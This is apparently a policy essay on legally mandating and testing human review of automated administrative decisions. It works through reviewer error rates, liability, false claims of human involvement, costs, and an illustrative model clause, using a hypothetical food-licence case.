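The regulator can't yet say whether Ingrid's review prevents more mistakes than it adds. If *f*, the share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns, is 1%, then by the earlier formula her review reduces mistakes only when the software's error rate is above 3.2%. But because *h* is uncertain, that threshold could be anywhere from 2.2% to 5.3%. If the software gets 4% of cases wrong, her review could be reducing mistakes or increasing them.

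Showing that *f* is as low as 1% is even harder. If the authority also plants 40 correct refusals and Ingrid overturns none of them, her true rate of wrongly overturning decisions could still be about 7%. She would have to leave about 300 correct decisions alone before the authority could be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%.

If ten officials were each tested with 40 errors and together caught 120 of the 400, the range for the office's overall catch rate would narrow to about 26% to 34%. The range would be wider if the officials differed a lot, and one who catches nothing could go unnoticed in the average.

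Knowing which kinds of error Ingrid misses may be more useful than knowing her total. If she caught 11 of 20 faulty sensors but only one of 20 empty cold stores, the authority knows to train her to spot empty cold stores. An outside auditor should choose the errors, because an authority that wants a good score can plant easy ones. A low catch rate should lead to an inspection and a plan for improvement, not an automatic fine, because a fine would give the authority more reason to make the test easy.

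### Sanctions, liability and false claims

It is fairly easy to prove that nobody reviewed a decision, but hard for an outsider to prove that somebody reviewed it badly. The organisation has the logs, so it should have to prove that a proper review took place. If it can't, the affected company should be able to have the decision set aside. The regulator should be able to fine organisations that skip reviews, hide information from reviewers or refuse to test them. If reviewers keep doing badly in the tests, the regulator should be able to order smaller caseloads or stop the organisation from using the software.

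Setting aside a refusal doesn't compensate the soup company for its spoiled soup. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new Product Liability Directive. Bauer explains that it lets courts presume in some cases that a product was defective and caused the damage. But it entitles only natural persons to compensation, so the soup company would need a claim under other law.

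Contracts could fill part of this gap. A firm that supplies reviewers might promise to pay its client several times the client's loss if a reviewer misses a mistake, which would be expensive for a firm whose reviewers approve everything without checking. But an English court will not enforce such a penalty if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, and Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has accepted preserving human expertise as such an interest. The soup company also would not usually be a party to the contract.

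The individual reviewer should not owe damages for an honest mistake. If Ingrid risked paying for every wrongly renewed licence, she would have a strong reason to confirm the software's refusals, since part of the blame would fall on the software. Her employer can still discipline her if she had the time and means to examine a file and didn't. Criminal and employment law already deals with deliberate falsification.

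Organisations also gain from claiming more human involvement than they have. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare such claims with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green they are. They note that the law can encourage these claims, because data protection rights often apply only when no human is involved. In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling warns that terms such as "human in the loop" can mislead. Neither work measures how common false claims are.

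Human involvement can mean even less than supervision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes an arrangement in which people only determine how a system works at a high level. A company told that a human was "involved" could reasonably assume that someone had reviewed its case, even if people had only played this high-level role. The law should therefore prohibit an organisation from saying that a person reviewed a decision unless someone examined that particular case. An organisation that makes a false claim because it misunderstood its own process should have to correct it, and should also pay a fine if it knew the claim was false.

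### What would it cost?

*Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the UK regulator ICO, estimates that reading and understanding ICO's new guidance will cost each organisation £111. The total would be about £4.9 million if all of the roughly 44,000 British businesses that ICO thinks use automated decision-making read it once. The assessment does not estimate the cost of changing procedures or of human review itself, and it covers only decisions about people.

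The assessment also lists a saving of £4.7 million a year on legal advice as a benefit of the guidance, but one of its footnotes attributes that saving to the 2025 Act, so it shouldn't count in favour of the guidance. The assessment predicts that the benefits will exceed the costs overall, but it doesn't have the figures to show this.

The assessment cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, and 67% said they checked it significantly. If those answers are accurate, many organisations already pay for some review, so a legal duty would cost them less than it seems. But the survey doesn't show how many of these checks would catch a planted error.

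An invented example gives a rough idea of the staff costs. If the food authority refuses 400 licences a year and each review takes 45 minutes, the reviews take 300 hours, or £12,000 at £40 an hour. Testing the reviewers with 40 planted errors and 200 blind second decisions takes another 180 hours, or £7,200, which is 60% of the cost of the reviews.

The same tests would add only 2.4% to the cost of review for an authority with 10,000 refusals, because the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of decisions. Small authorities should therefore be able to share test files and second reviewers, since otherwise the law would put the heaviest burden on organisations that make the fewest decisions.

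### A model clause

The wording below is illustrative and doesn't come from any existing law. A schedule to the law would list the types of decision that need review, such as licence refusals, and state whether review happens before the decision takes effect or on request.

> 1\. An organisation that uses software to make or largely determine a decision listed in the Schedule must have a person review that decision as the Schedule requires, whether or not the software uses personal data.

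The duty falls on the deployer. The words "largely determine" prevent it from escaping the duty by adding an official who follows the software.

> 2\. The reviewer must look for errors and for circumstances that the software did not take into account. The organisation must ensure that she has the authority, competence, information and time to do so, and must not penalise her for disagreeing with the software.

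This states the reviewer's job. It omits dignity because most affected parties are companies, though lawmakers could add it for one-person firms.

> 3\. A provider that markets software for such decisions must supply the records, explanations and controls that the reviewer needs. No contract may exclude this duty.

Without the ban on exclusions, a large supplier could remove the duty from its contracts with small authorities.

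> 4\. The organisation must tell the addressee that software made or largely determined the decision, what facts and rule it was based on, and how to request a review. It must not claim that a person reviewed the decision unless that person examined the case.

The first sentence makes an informed objection possible. The second covers false claims to customers and regulators as well as to the addressee.

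> 5\. The addressee, or anyone else who faces a serious loss from the decision, may request a review within 14 days by identifying a factual error or omission in the decision. The organisation must answer within five working days.

Fourteen days gives a small company time to find the calibration certificate. Five working days may be too short for a laboratory analysis, so the Schedule could allow longer for tariff disputes.

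> 6\. A request suspends the decision, and any existing permission continues until the organisation answers. The organisation may refuse to suspend the decision if it records why delay would cause serious harm to others. It must then answer within two working days.

The soup company could keep working past Friday unless the authority had evidence of danger. A marketplace could keep a lamp's listing offline because of the fire risk, but would have to check the test certificate promptly.

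> 7\. Each year, the organisation must have an independent person test its reviewers with planted errors and blind second decisions. It must publish the results and their margin of error. The regulator may waive a type of review if the evidence shows that it does more harm than good.

The published margin of error would discourage people from reading too much into 12 out of 40. The waiver answers Lobel's objection, but the organisation has to produce the evidence.

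> 8\. If the organisation cannot show that it complied, the addressee may have the decision set aside and claim compensation for the resulting loss. The regulator may impose fines or suspend use of the software. A reviewer is not personally liable for an honest mistake.

Compensation is the most expensive part of the clause, and public authorities would probably resist it. Without it, an authority that wrongly closed a plant for a month could let it reopen and owe nothing for the lost sales. Lawmakers who find full compensation too costly could cap it, but a cap far below the usual loss would make it cheaper for authorities to pay for some mistakes than to prevent them.
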